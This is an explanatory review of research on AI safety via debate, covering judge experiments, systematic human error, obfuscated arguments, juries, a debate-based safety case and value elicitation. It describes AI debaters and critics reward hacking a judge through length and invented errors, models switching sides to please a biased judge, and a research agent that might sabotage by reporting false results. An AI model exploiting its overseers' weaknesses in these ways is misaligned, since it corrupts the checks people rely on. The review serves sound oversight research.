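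The questions were hard for people outside these professions. In the cases where GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its research suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Nobody argued against GPT-4, so this experiment shows what an opponent would have to overcome but doesn't test whether debate would succeed.

### Rhetoric that moves the verdict

Having a second AI argue the other side may not be enough to lead judges to the right verdict if they respond to how the arguments sound. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with four detective stories in which the culprit is known. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judge had not read the story and relied on the debaters' accounts, but both debaters had instructions to stick to its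 facts.

The researchers produced an ordinary version of each debate and 64 altered versions. In each altered version, one side argued in a style meant to exploit a known bias, such as the tendency to mistake length for quality. They altered the honest side as often as the dishonest side. Each of 369 people then read one debate and named the culprit.

The altered style moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. This figure is half of a larger difference:

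shift = ½ × [share choosing A when A uses the style − share choosing A when B uses it]

Moving a style from one debater to the other changed about 17 verdicts in 100 when the story and suspects stayed the same. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it had moved at least one of six AI judges towards the altered side and none away from it. The 8.6-point shift therefore measures the effect of rhetoric chosen because it was likely to work. This is a suitable way to test whether a weakness exists, but not to estimate how often it would matter. The shift also had nothing to do with truth. An honest debater could have used the same style, and the experiment did not include debates where both sides used it.

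People who correctly identified the side using the altered style voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This gap doesn't show that warning judges would protect them, because participants answered the question about style after giving their verdict. Those who had already rejected a debater's case may have been more willing to call it manipulative.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest debater, who accused the real culprit, spoke first, and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. However, the order was fixed within each story, with the honest debater speaking first in two stories and second in the other two. The stories in which the honest debater spoke second may have been harder.

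The experiment had no consultancy condition, and judges gave no verdict before reading the debate. It therefore shows that judges can still be manipulated when a debater faces an opponent, but not whether they would have reached better or worse verdicts without the debate.

### Why the results differ

The experiments gave judges different kinds of help and measured it against different alternatives:

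| Study | What debaters could offer the judge | Accuracy with debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Verified quotations from a hidden story | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Rahman and colleagues | Arguments citing sources | 70% | 60% with consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues, main debate group | What the model already knew | 58% | 49% with consultancy |
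| Recchia and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | One argument per side, plus a chat | 73% | 75% for the model alone |

The best result comes from the experiment where judges could trust the evidence most. They could be sure that a highlighted quotation was in the story, so the debaters could argue only about what it meant. In the supersonic debate, by contrast, one side says that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and the other says that nobody had a reliable supersonic airliner. One of them has the facts wrong, but a judge who hasn't heard of Concorde can't tell which from the transcript alone and must decide whom to believe.

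Judges' prior knowledge also limits how much they can gain. A judge who has never seen the story starts at 50% accuracy, so almost any reliable information helps. AI judges that already know 85% of the answers can improve less and could lose more accuracy, which Carro and colleagues think may explain why their AI judges gained less than Khan's. A judge with a firm mistaken belief has more room to improve, but first has to accept that the belief is wrong.

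The gap in ability between debaters and judge has a less consistent effect. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, which found that debate without hidden information can make AI judges less accurate when they are much weaker than the debaters or are the same model as them. In Carro and colleagues' own experiment, debate helped human judges but made small AI models worse, even though the gap was presumably largest for the humans. Debate may work best with a moderate gap, but people and models evidently differ as judges in other ways too.

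Short debates also limit how much each side can expose the other's errors and answer criticism, which is how debate is supposed to work. In Recchia and colleagues' test, each side made its case and neither replied. Parrish and colleagues allowed one or two turns. These failures are therefore stronger evidence against presenting two opposing opinions than against a full debate.

The choice of baseline can decide whether debate seems worthwhile. A consultant that is wrong half the time is a good test of how judges cope with an adviser that may be lying, but a poor model of an assistant that is usually right. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing debate with open consultancy, in which the AI system argues for the answer it rates most likely to be correct. They knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten this baseline with human judges and a leading model.

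Rahman and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how high that bar is. If a consultant is right with probability r, and judges respond to right and wrong consultants as they did in the experiment, then

accuracy with consultancy = 84% × r + 37% × (1 − r)

When r is about 0.7, this equals the 70% accuracy that judges reached with debate. If the consultant were right more often than that, people would have judged these claims better by hearing from it alone. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 got 85% of the questions right before reading any debate, well above the human judges' accuracy after debate.

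That comparison favours consultancy only if the model is trying to answer correctly. A model that is right 85% of the time in ordinary use might mislead people on the questions where it has something to gain, and they could not predict this from its past accuracy. Debate has to be useful in that situation, so a fair evaluation needs both baselines. One tests whether debate protects judges from a dishonest adviser, and the other measures how much accuracy judges lose by using debate when the adviser is honest.

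### Whether judges followed the argument

With only two possible answers, people can be right by luck. Suppose every judge either followed the argument to the right answer or guessed. An accuracy of 84% would then mean that 68% of judges had followed it, and 58% would mean that only about 15% had. These figures are only illustrative, because real judges also rely on half-understood points and prior beliefs.

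Judges' explanations give a little insight into how they reached their verdicts. In the detective experiment, 242 people explained their verdicts. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. This might mean that judges should concentrate on physical evidence, or only that it happened to point to the culprit in these stories. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, people said they relied on the AI because it was usually right, or because their own research agreed with it. Either reason could lead them to a correct answer without understanding the law or surgery involved.

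Rahman and colleagues examined the arguments instead. Two language models classified the debaters' methods, identifying conflicting evidence in about two thirds of cases and few emotional appeals. These results don't show which parts of the arguments persuaded the judges.

A better test would ask judges to point out the error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note in *FindTheFlaws* that oversight research has mostly checked whether judges accept or reject a solution, and much less often whether they reject it for the right reason. They collected solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, many with expert notes on what is wrong. Some of the programming examples include a faulty solution and an argument that places the fault in the wrong part of it. A judge persuaded by such an argument would count as correct in most debate experiments.

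Understanding gained from a debate should also carry over to related questions. For example, someone who learns that supersonic airliners existed should be better able to judge whether a crash in 2000 involved one. Carro and colleagues tested this with 89 people, who answered one question, read a debate about it and then answered a different question on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. The second figure had a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 67%, and the comparison with guessing gave p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests.

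Carro and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the benefit seems to transfer, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% that judges reached on the question that was debated. But that difference is uncertain by about 14 points in either direction, and the second question may have been easier than the first. The experiment therefore does not establish that judges could apply what they had read to anything beyond the debated question.

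## What happens to debate when the judge errs systematically?

Some of the judges' mistakes in these experiments followed patterns. People who began with a mistaken general belief usually got the specific question wrong too, and a manipulative style of argument moved verdicts towards whichever side used it. Most of the AI debaters were ordinary language models that had not been trained against these judges. A system that learns from thousands of verdicts could find such patterns and exploit them in its debates.

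### A computation too large to run

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, describes debate as a shortcut through a large computation, which he calls M. M splits a question into smaller ones, splits those again, and puts only the smallest to a person. The person is H, an "oracle" that M can consult but not look inside:

H(question) = a probability for each possible answer

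H gives probabilities because a person may answer the same question differently on different days. M combines the answers into a result, M(H). Counting the primes up to a billion, for example, would mean asking a person about every number and adding up the answers. Nobody could do that, so debaters instead follow one disputed part of the count down to a single number.

This separates the question of whether M(H) would be right if someone ran M in full from the question of whether trained debaters give the answer M(H) would have given.

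In the earlier example, Alice claimed that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, and lost when the judge saw that 9 = 3 × 3. Suppose instead that the judge believes 9 is prime. M would then also count seven primes, and the judge would accept all of Alice's smaller claims. The debate would reach the same answer as M with less work, but that answer would be wrong.

M can ask the same question several times to correct for a person's random errors, but it has to ask something else if the errors are systematic. For example, many people think that 91 is prime. Asking them again won't help, but they can confirm that 7 × 13 = 91. A designer can build in that kind of alternative question only for errors somebody already knows about, and Irving is interested in the errors that nobody has found.

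### A budget for wrong answers

His assumption is that such errors are rare:

H is wrong on at most a share ε of the questions drawn from μ

Here ε (epsilon) is a small number, such as 1%, and μ (mu) is a distribution, which gives how often each question comes up. The assumption limits the number of errors but not where they occur.

Irving then changes the debate so that Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may reject the human's answers to at most a fraction ε of the questions and replace them with whatever he likes.

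Suppose the debate is about how many primes there are from 1 to 100, and ε is 10%. There are 25, but people mistake six other numbers for primes, so their answers give a count of 31. Under the ordinary rules, Alice could win with the false claim that there are at least 30. Now Bob can overturn ten answers, which brings the count down to 21, and she loses. Bob doesn't need to know which six answers are wrong. As long as people make no more than ten mistakes, he can always cancel them by overturning ten answers, so no false claim of this kind can win.

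Some true claims lose as well. Alice can still win with "at least 20", but not with "at least 25". She can't win with "fewer than 25" either, because Bob can defeat that claim by leaving the answers alone. When a claim and its denial both lose, the debate leaves the question open. Alice also can't win with "exactly 25", because Bob can refute it by changing a single answer. In general, Irving says, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives errors in a share ε of the answers.

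That result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving is less sure what happens when their computing power is limited, because Bob could then guard only against sets of errors with a short enough description.

Bob has to fix his rejections in advance, or he could reject any answer that hurt his case, but a list covering every possible question would be too long to write down. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff. The program can ask Cliff whether he rejects the human's answer to any question, restoring him to his saved state each time so that his answers stay consistent. Before the debate, it tests him on random questions from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many answers.

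Cliff then has to work out his whole strategy before the debate begins, which may be very hard. Irving would prefer to build it during the debate, but he doesn't know how, because the questions put to the human can overlap across branches.

### Ordinary questions and debated questions

The guarantee also depends on which questions the share ε refers to. Suppose people answer 10,000 ordinary questions and get 100 wrong, an error rate of 1%. If trained debaters can steer every dispute to one of those 100, the judge will be wrong every time, even though the error rate on ordinary questions is still 1%.

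Irving therefore distinguishes the natural distribution, the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, the questions trained debaters put to them. Researchers can observe the induced distribution by watching the debaters, but those questions may be strange ones on which nobody has tested human judgment. They may not know the natural distribution at all. Either way, researchers are assuming that people answer all but a share ε of the questions correctly.

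Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, asked in a comment on Irving's post how anyone would choose ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can check, but many important questions have no known right answers to compare people's answers with.

Dai also doubted that many important claims have arguments that would survive Bob's rejections. He imagined replacing the human with an oracle that can determine whether any computer program will eventually stop. Once Bob sees which program the debate is about, he rejects every oracle answer that bears on it. Those answers are a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs, so he stays well within his budget, and Alice loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle.

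In his published reply, Irving offers two ways to set ε but doesn't address the analogy. One is to answer a sample of questions much more carefully, with larger teams, more expertise and more time, and see how often the ordinary answers were wrong. This requires knowing μ, which he says is hard. This method would also miss any error that the careful teams share with everyone else.

The other option is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. Irving says this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest ε that still allows useful work, which need not match how often people are wrong. If useful work requires an ε of at most 2% and people are wrong about 5% of the questions, the system will seem to work well, but false claims can still win.

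Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected to describing human error with one number. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation pushes their mistakes in a particular direction. An ε measured with rested judges in a laboratory might not hold for judges facing a debater that has learned to tire them out.

### Juries

Another approach is to lower the error rate itself by using several judges. Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at AISI, proposes "debate-by-jury". Voudouris (2026) explains in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer an argument towards a single judge's blind spots. Juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but they can amplify a bias that the jurors share.

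Suppose each juror is wrong about 5% of questions, and each has different blind spots. A debater facing one juror can exploit one question in 20. A debater facing three jurors needs a question that at least two of them get wrong, and only about one in 140 qualifies. With nine jurors, the majority is wrong on about one question in 30,000. This makes ε much smaller but not zero, and in a computation with a billion small questions, the majority would still be wrong on tens of thousands.

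If all nine jurors have the same blind spots, the figure stays at one in 20. On questions that most jurors are likely to get wrong, a majority vote does worse than a single juror.

*SLMJury* gives a formula for cases in between. If each of K judges has an error rate e, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ (rho), then

variance of the share of wrong votes = e(1 − e)/K × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

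At ρ = 0 the variance is divided by the number of judges, K, and at ρ = 1 it is the same as for one judge. In between, the jury is equivalent to K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ] independent judges. For example, nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.4 are equivalent to about two independent judges.

AI judges seem to share many of their errors, so adding more judges may help little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language models was worth only 2.0 to 2.4 independent judges. In *SLMJury*'s (2026) tests, the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model.

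Letting the jurors talk can make matters worse, since copies of one AI model tend to give in to the majority. On three-member panels of such copies, Carro and colleagues found that minority jurors gave up a correct answer in 26% of cases and a wrong one in 18%. On seven-member panels that mixed several models and personas, minority jurors gave up a correct answer in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 28%. Those on mixed panels of three also gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones, though that result could be due to chance.

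Those debaters argued for fixed statements, so they could not search for claims that would fool a particular panel. Carro and colleagues point out that their results therefore concern average cases. According to their summary of a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, the worst claim an adversary could reach is what matters for debate.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate can also fail when the judge answers every question correctly. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described "obfuscated arguments", which are flawed arguments that a dishonest debater can make without knowing where the flaw is.

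Suppose Alice offers a 100-step proof with exactly one false step, and neither she nor Bob can tell which it is. Bob knows the conclusion is wrong, but the usual rules require him to point to a bad step, so he picks one at random. 99 times in 100, the judge checks that step carefully and finds it sound. Alice then wins, even though M would have checked all 100 steps and found the false one, so the debate fails to reach M(H), which is the right answer here.

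The theorems about debate avoid this by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the flaw. Real debaters may find it easy to build a convincing wrong argument but practically impossible to identify its flaw.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true instead of picking out the false one. Alice then chooses one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that smaller claim until they reach one the judge can settle.

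In the example, Bob gives each step a probability of 99%. If the steps were independent, the chance that all 100 hold would be 0.99^100, or about 37%, so Alice's proof no longer establishes her conclusion. She also can't show that Bob is wrong about any particular step, because she doesn't know which one is false and her own estimate for each step is no better than his.

But Bob could do the same to a sound proof. If he gives each of its 100 true steps a 99% probability of being correct, the probability for the whole proof again comes out at 37%. Alice knows that each step should get 100%, but a judge who errs once in every hundred checks could not tell 99% from 100%.

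The protocol's guarantee therefore assumes that a true claim has some stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the estimates. A chain of 100 steps is unstable, but an argument from ten independent pieces of evidence is stable if any six would be enough. Even if Bob lowers the probability of each piece from 100% to 90%, the chance that at least six hold is still 99.8%. If the assumption holds, an honest debater can win without much more computing power than the opponent.

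Irving's rule about rejected answers imposes a similar requirement. In both cases an honest debater has to find an argument that still holds without some of its details, because a correct argument that depends on every detail will lose. It is unclear how many true and important claims have such arguments.

### Evidence that can all be wrong together

The stable argument above had ten *independent* pieces of evidence. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that evidence about whether an AI system is safe will usually be correlated. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on keeping the next generation of AI systems safe. At each stage, somebody has to combine the results into one estimate of how likely the new system is to be secretly pursuing its own goals.

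Suppose ten experiments each give a result that is three times as likely if the system is safe as if it is not. If the odds start out even, ten independent results raise the probability that the system is safe to 99.998%. But if all ten rely on the same method, so that they would all be right or wrong together, they count as one result and the probability is 75%. Each experiment may be sound, in which case a judge who checked all ten would find no mistake.

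The same problem affects Bob's estimates. When he gives each of 100 steps a 99% chance of being true, the whole proof has a 37% chance of being true if the steps are independent, but a 99% chance if they all depend on a single assumption that has a 1% chance of being false.

A debater could object that the ten experiments are not independent, but the judge would then have to decide how closely related they are. Bowkis and colleagues class this as a task with no clear standard of success, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Breaking the question into parts doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to judge how the parts fit together. They conclude that debate and recursive reward modelling may not work for this purpose, because neither has a good way to combine correlated evidence.

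Relying on AI agents may also make errors more correlated, since agents that share training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) may make the same mistakes. Training for human approval tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they are least likely to catch.

### What a safety case needs from people

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving set out what such an argument would need if it rested on debate. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The case makes four claims:

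- Training has made the agent good at debate.
- An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- The agent stays honest during use, because training continues.
- The setting can tolerate occasional errors.

The judges matter most for the second claim. Being good at debate means winning, and winning implies honesty only if the human answers lead M to the truth. People have to be right often enough about the questions the agent's debates bring to them, not just about most things, and those questions will change as the agent's research moves into new areas. Irving starts his post from this problem, saying that the sketch identifies systematic human error as a weak point.

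Good judges would not be enough either. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the case for debate also assumes that training converges, that the debaters explore enough strategies, and that obfuscated arguments are not a problem. Exploration matters because both debaters could keep quiet about a flaw. Whichever of them mentioned it would win more often, so training should end the silence, but only if one of them tries mentioning it.

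### Training against a judge with fixed weaknesses

The sketch needs evidence about what debaters learn when trained against an imperfect judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI model replaces the human rater. Reward hacking means learning to exploit errors in the reward instead of doing the task better.

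A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge stayed the same throughout, so its weaknesses didn't change. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which argued against the solution before the judge decided. The solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic got the rest, so six favourable verdicts gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

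Taking eight verdicts evens out the judge's random errors, but a wrong solution that fools the judge every time still gets full marks. The baseline model learned to write such solutions, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth as at the start, and accuracy reached its peak and remained there. The peak was also slightly higher:

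| Source of reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Program that checks the answer | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer-checking program. Kenton and colleagues consider the two-point gain less important than the absence of a later decline in accuracy. When nobody can check the answers, nobody can tell when the baseline's accuracy has peaked and its training should stop.

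This worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge found persuasive, and it soon won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such restrictions, models trained with debate will probably learn to exploit the judge by default.

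In Irving's terms, the researchers knew where the judge's error was, namely in its bias toward length. They could see that the critic was winning too often because they had the right answers to check its wins against. A word limit does not address weaknesses in the judge that nobody has noticed.

Wells and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result from a similar experiment. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the task. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could mostly solve before training, and then limited its reasoning.

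Kenton and colleagues also prompted some solvers to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and these solvers reached about the same peak accuracy as the others. This is a mild test, as the researchers acknowledge, because an instruction in a prompt is much easier to train away than a goal the model has learned.

Another result bears on the hope that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The researchers trained the critic separately, using the right answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing this judge of the correct verdict.

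### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues studied the judge's verdicts without training any debaters. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, open consultancy, the proposer argued for its own answer and there was no critic.

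They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. The last two columns show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the claims for themselves, according to a review of the transcripts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
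| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two results are not. With a simpler judge prompt, the first gain fell to 7.3 points but was still significant.

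Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated what the critic said as a claim to check. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said. Since neither condition held in either pairing, the experiment can't show which mattered more. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

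Where debate helped, judges accepted between 7 and 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions. Accepting a wrong solution does more harm in training than rejecting a correct one, because rewarding it teaches the model to produce more like it. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not bring the same benefit on the programming problems, so the gain didn't come simply from giving the judge more to read.

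Judges who saw a useful critic were within three points of the critic's own accuracy. This is reassuring if the critic is trying to be right, as these critics were. But a critic trained to win might learn to make claims that pass a quick check, and the critics in Kenton and colleagues' experiment did learn to quibble over the wording of problems.

The two experiments seem to disagree about whether the debaters should get a second turn. In Elasky and colleagues' tests, almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues also saw no advantage from a rebuttal with their usual judge. But when they weakened the judge by limiting it to fifty words and stopping it from reasoning before it answered, letting the solver reply made the judge's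 verdicts more reliable and the solver more accurate. Critics facing this weak judge had learned to bluff, often by inventing errors, which the solver could correct in its reply. Elasky and colleagues' critics had no such training, and they erred mostly by endorsing wrong solutions.

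## Can debate elicit values when there is no correct answer to check against?

The experiments that scored judges' accuracy used questions whose answers the researchers already knew, but researchers eventually want to use debate on questions whose answers nobody can look up. Irving and Askell point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that anyone with another source of truth would train models on it directly. Without one, researchers can't measure whether a debate reached the right answer.

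Alice and Bob's dispute about Bali depended on passports and January weather, which the judge could check. Suppose she asks instead whether to spend £2,000 on the holiday or give it to charity. The debaters can still argue about facts, such as what the charity achieves. But even when they agree on the facts, she has to decide how to weigh her own pleasure against a stranger's need. Someone who judges a debate about supersonic aircraft well may not judge this one well.

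### Testing part of a verdict

Researchers can sometimes tell that a set of verdicts is wrong without knowing the right ones. For example, a proposed debate version of Bertrand and Mullainathan's study would use résumés that are identical except for the name, so verdicts that differed by name would show discrimination. Irving and Askell suggest that an argument based on the name might look so obviously racist that it would turn some judges against discriminating.

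Suppose that, without debate, judges would interview 60 in 100 applicants with white-sounding names and 45 in 100 with African American-sounding names. After debates, they interview 50 in 100 of each. The bias the researchers were looking for has gone, but they still don't know whether 50 is the right number or whether the judges picked the right 50. Judges who tossed a coin would also pass this test, as would judges who favoured expensive universities in both groups.

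Researchers would therefore learn more from a remaining gap than from its absence. Even then, they are relying on the normative assumption that names should make no difference. Nearly everyone accepts that assumption, but people disagree about which other facts should be irrelevant to the £2,000 decision, such as whether the stranger lives nearby.

Judges in a debate would know they were in an experiment, unlike the employers in the original study, so they may hide a bias instead of dropping it.

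Researchers can also recruit judges who disagree at the start, as Rahman and colleagues did with COVID-19, and check whether the debate brings them closer together. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another favour the charity, and after the debate 70% of both do. The judges may have converged through reflection, or one skilful debater could have persuaded both groups. To find out, the researchers could swap the debaters' sides and repeat the debate with two new groups. If 70% of these favour the holiday, the agreement came from the debater's skill. If 70% favour the charity again, skill doesn't explain the agreement, although the judges may still share a bias.

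Judges who stay apart haven't necessarily failed to reflect, since some disagreements may survive even in reflective equilibrium.

### AI debates about moral questions

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested debate on questions without an answer key. They collected 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. Four language models answered each question several times, then a reworded version. The researchers kept the 145 questions on which each model's answer stayed the same, and treated that answer as the model's belief. The judge was another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the results may not apply to human judges.

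Before some of the debates, a model read a description of the judge and chose which side to defend. The researchers wrote each description to clash with the model's belief. For example, a model that put duty above retribution would read that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side such a judge would like. Without a description, they rarely abandoned their own view. Having an opponent did not reliably discourage switching, since two of the models switched more often in debate than in consultancy and the other two switched less often.

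The judge never played the vindictive character and had instructions to be objective. So the experiment shows how models choose a side, but not whether telling a biased judge what she wants to hear would work. It still exposes a weakness in the original proposal, which lets debaters pick their own answers. If both pick the answer that the judge already favours, she hears no case against it. Researchers could tell this apart from two honest debaters agreeing on the truth if the question were factual, but not if it were moral.

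Speaking order also mattered. In some debates the models took turns, so the second speaker could answer the first's latest argument and had the last word. The judge favoured the second speaker by a clear margin in five of the six pairings. In other debates both models wrote at the same time, which let Carro and colleagues show the judge the same arguments in both orders and average the verdicts.

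Changing only the order of the arguments is an easy way to test a judge without an answer key. If the verdict flips, the judge was responding to something other than the arguments themselves. But a judge can also pass this test by ignoring the arguments and following its own beliefs. In these debates, the judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whoever was debating, and Carro and colleagues suspect that its beliefs explain much of this consistency.

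That suspicion also weakens their most encouraging result. Models won more often when they defended what they believed, which Carro and colleagues take as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may simply have shared the debaters' beliefs. If it sides with its own opinion 85% of the time, and a debater shares that opinion on 80% of questions, then the debater's success rate when defending its beliefs is

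0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71%

even if it argues equally well for both sides.

A different model, GPT-5-chat, then compared arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own belief, without being told which was which. It rated the arguments *against* the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. They also tended to contain more evidence and more attacks on the other side. Carro and colleagues suggest an analogy with people, who find lying demanding and often tell longer, more elaborate stories when they lie, but doubt that the same explanation holds for AI. If the pattern also holds with human judges, asking them to reward the best-written case could favour arguments that the debater doesn't accept.

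### Reflection or persuasion?

A debate could change the woman's mind about the £2,000 without helping her reflect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily AI systems can change people's minds. In its first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated subject did. AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

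The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been that they wrote more. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the human debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters with extra coaching.

Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

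Someone who is reflecting should respond differently to true and false reasons, so these results are worrying. But they are correlations, and the persuaders had no opponent to expose their false claims. An opponent might have helped, but an equally talkative one would also have doubled the number of claims the judge had to check. Limiting the length of each turn, as Kenton and colleagues did with their critic, would reduce that number.

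A more direct test could use a false claim that the researchers plan to correct. Say the woman's support for the gift rises from 40 to 55 after Alice tells her that the charity saves a life for every £100, and Bob then proves the figure wrong. If her support returns to 40, the increase depended on Alice's claim. If it falls only to 50, two thirds of the increase remains even though the claim behind it has been disproved. The researchers need to know only that the figure is false, not how much she ought to give. But this test can't assess an argument that makes no factual claim, such as Bob's argument that her own happiness matters too.

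Hackenburg and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and an AI system raised it by 21 pence. We can't tell from those figures whether the extra money reflected what people cared about. No AI system argued for keeping the bonus, and one that did might have lowered donations by just as much.

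About four and a half months later, people received another £1, and neither the canvassers nor the AI system had a detectable effect on what they gave. Among the 2,782 people who answered again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a statistically insignificant 0.4.

Asking again after a delay can therefore reveal that an answer was temporary. A machine trained on the answers people gave straight after these conversations would have mistaken most of a temporary change for a lasting preference. However, people also forget good reasons, and their values can change in ten months. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises current training methods because they treat people's preferences as fixed from the moment the data is collected, even though people keep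 changing. A lasting answer doesn't prove that someone reflected either, since a false claim that nobody corrects can influence a person for years.

### Are there settled values to uncover?

On Irving and Askell's view, debate clears away the ignorance and bias that hide what a person already values.

Others doubt that people have an answer before they are asked. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many people choose the safer bet but set a higher selling price for the riskier one, so which bet they seem to prefer depends on how the researcher asks. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference while answering. If so, debate is another way of asking that influences the answer. Sugden's doubt that there is a rational agent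 inside a faulty shell raises the same worry.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, take a position between these two. They agree that people construct preferences, but say that people do so from their reasons and values. In their model, someone facing a choice first evaluates each option by separate standards, such as honesty or health. She then weighs the standards against each other, as far as she can, and decides.

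One of their examples is a person who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Suppose she scores the options like this:

| | Political freedom | Material security |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 9 | 2 |
| Move | 2 | 8 |

If freedom has weight *w* and security has weight 1 − *w*, staying is better when

9w + 2(1 − w) > 2w + 8(1 − w)

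which is true when *w* is above about 0.46. Someone whose weight is a settled 0.6 should stay. If she is leaning towards moving because she overestimates the risk of poverty, a debate could correct her and uncover what she really prefers.

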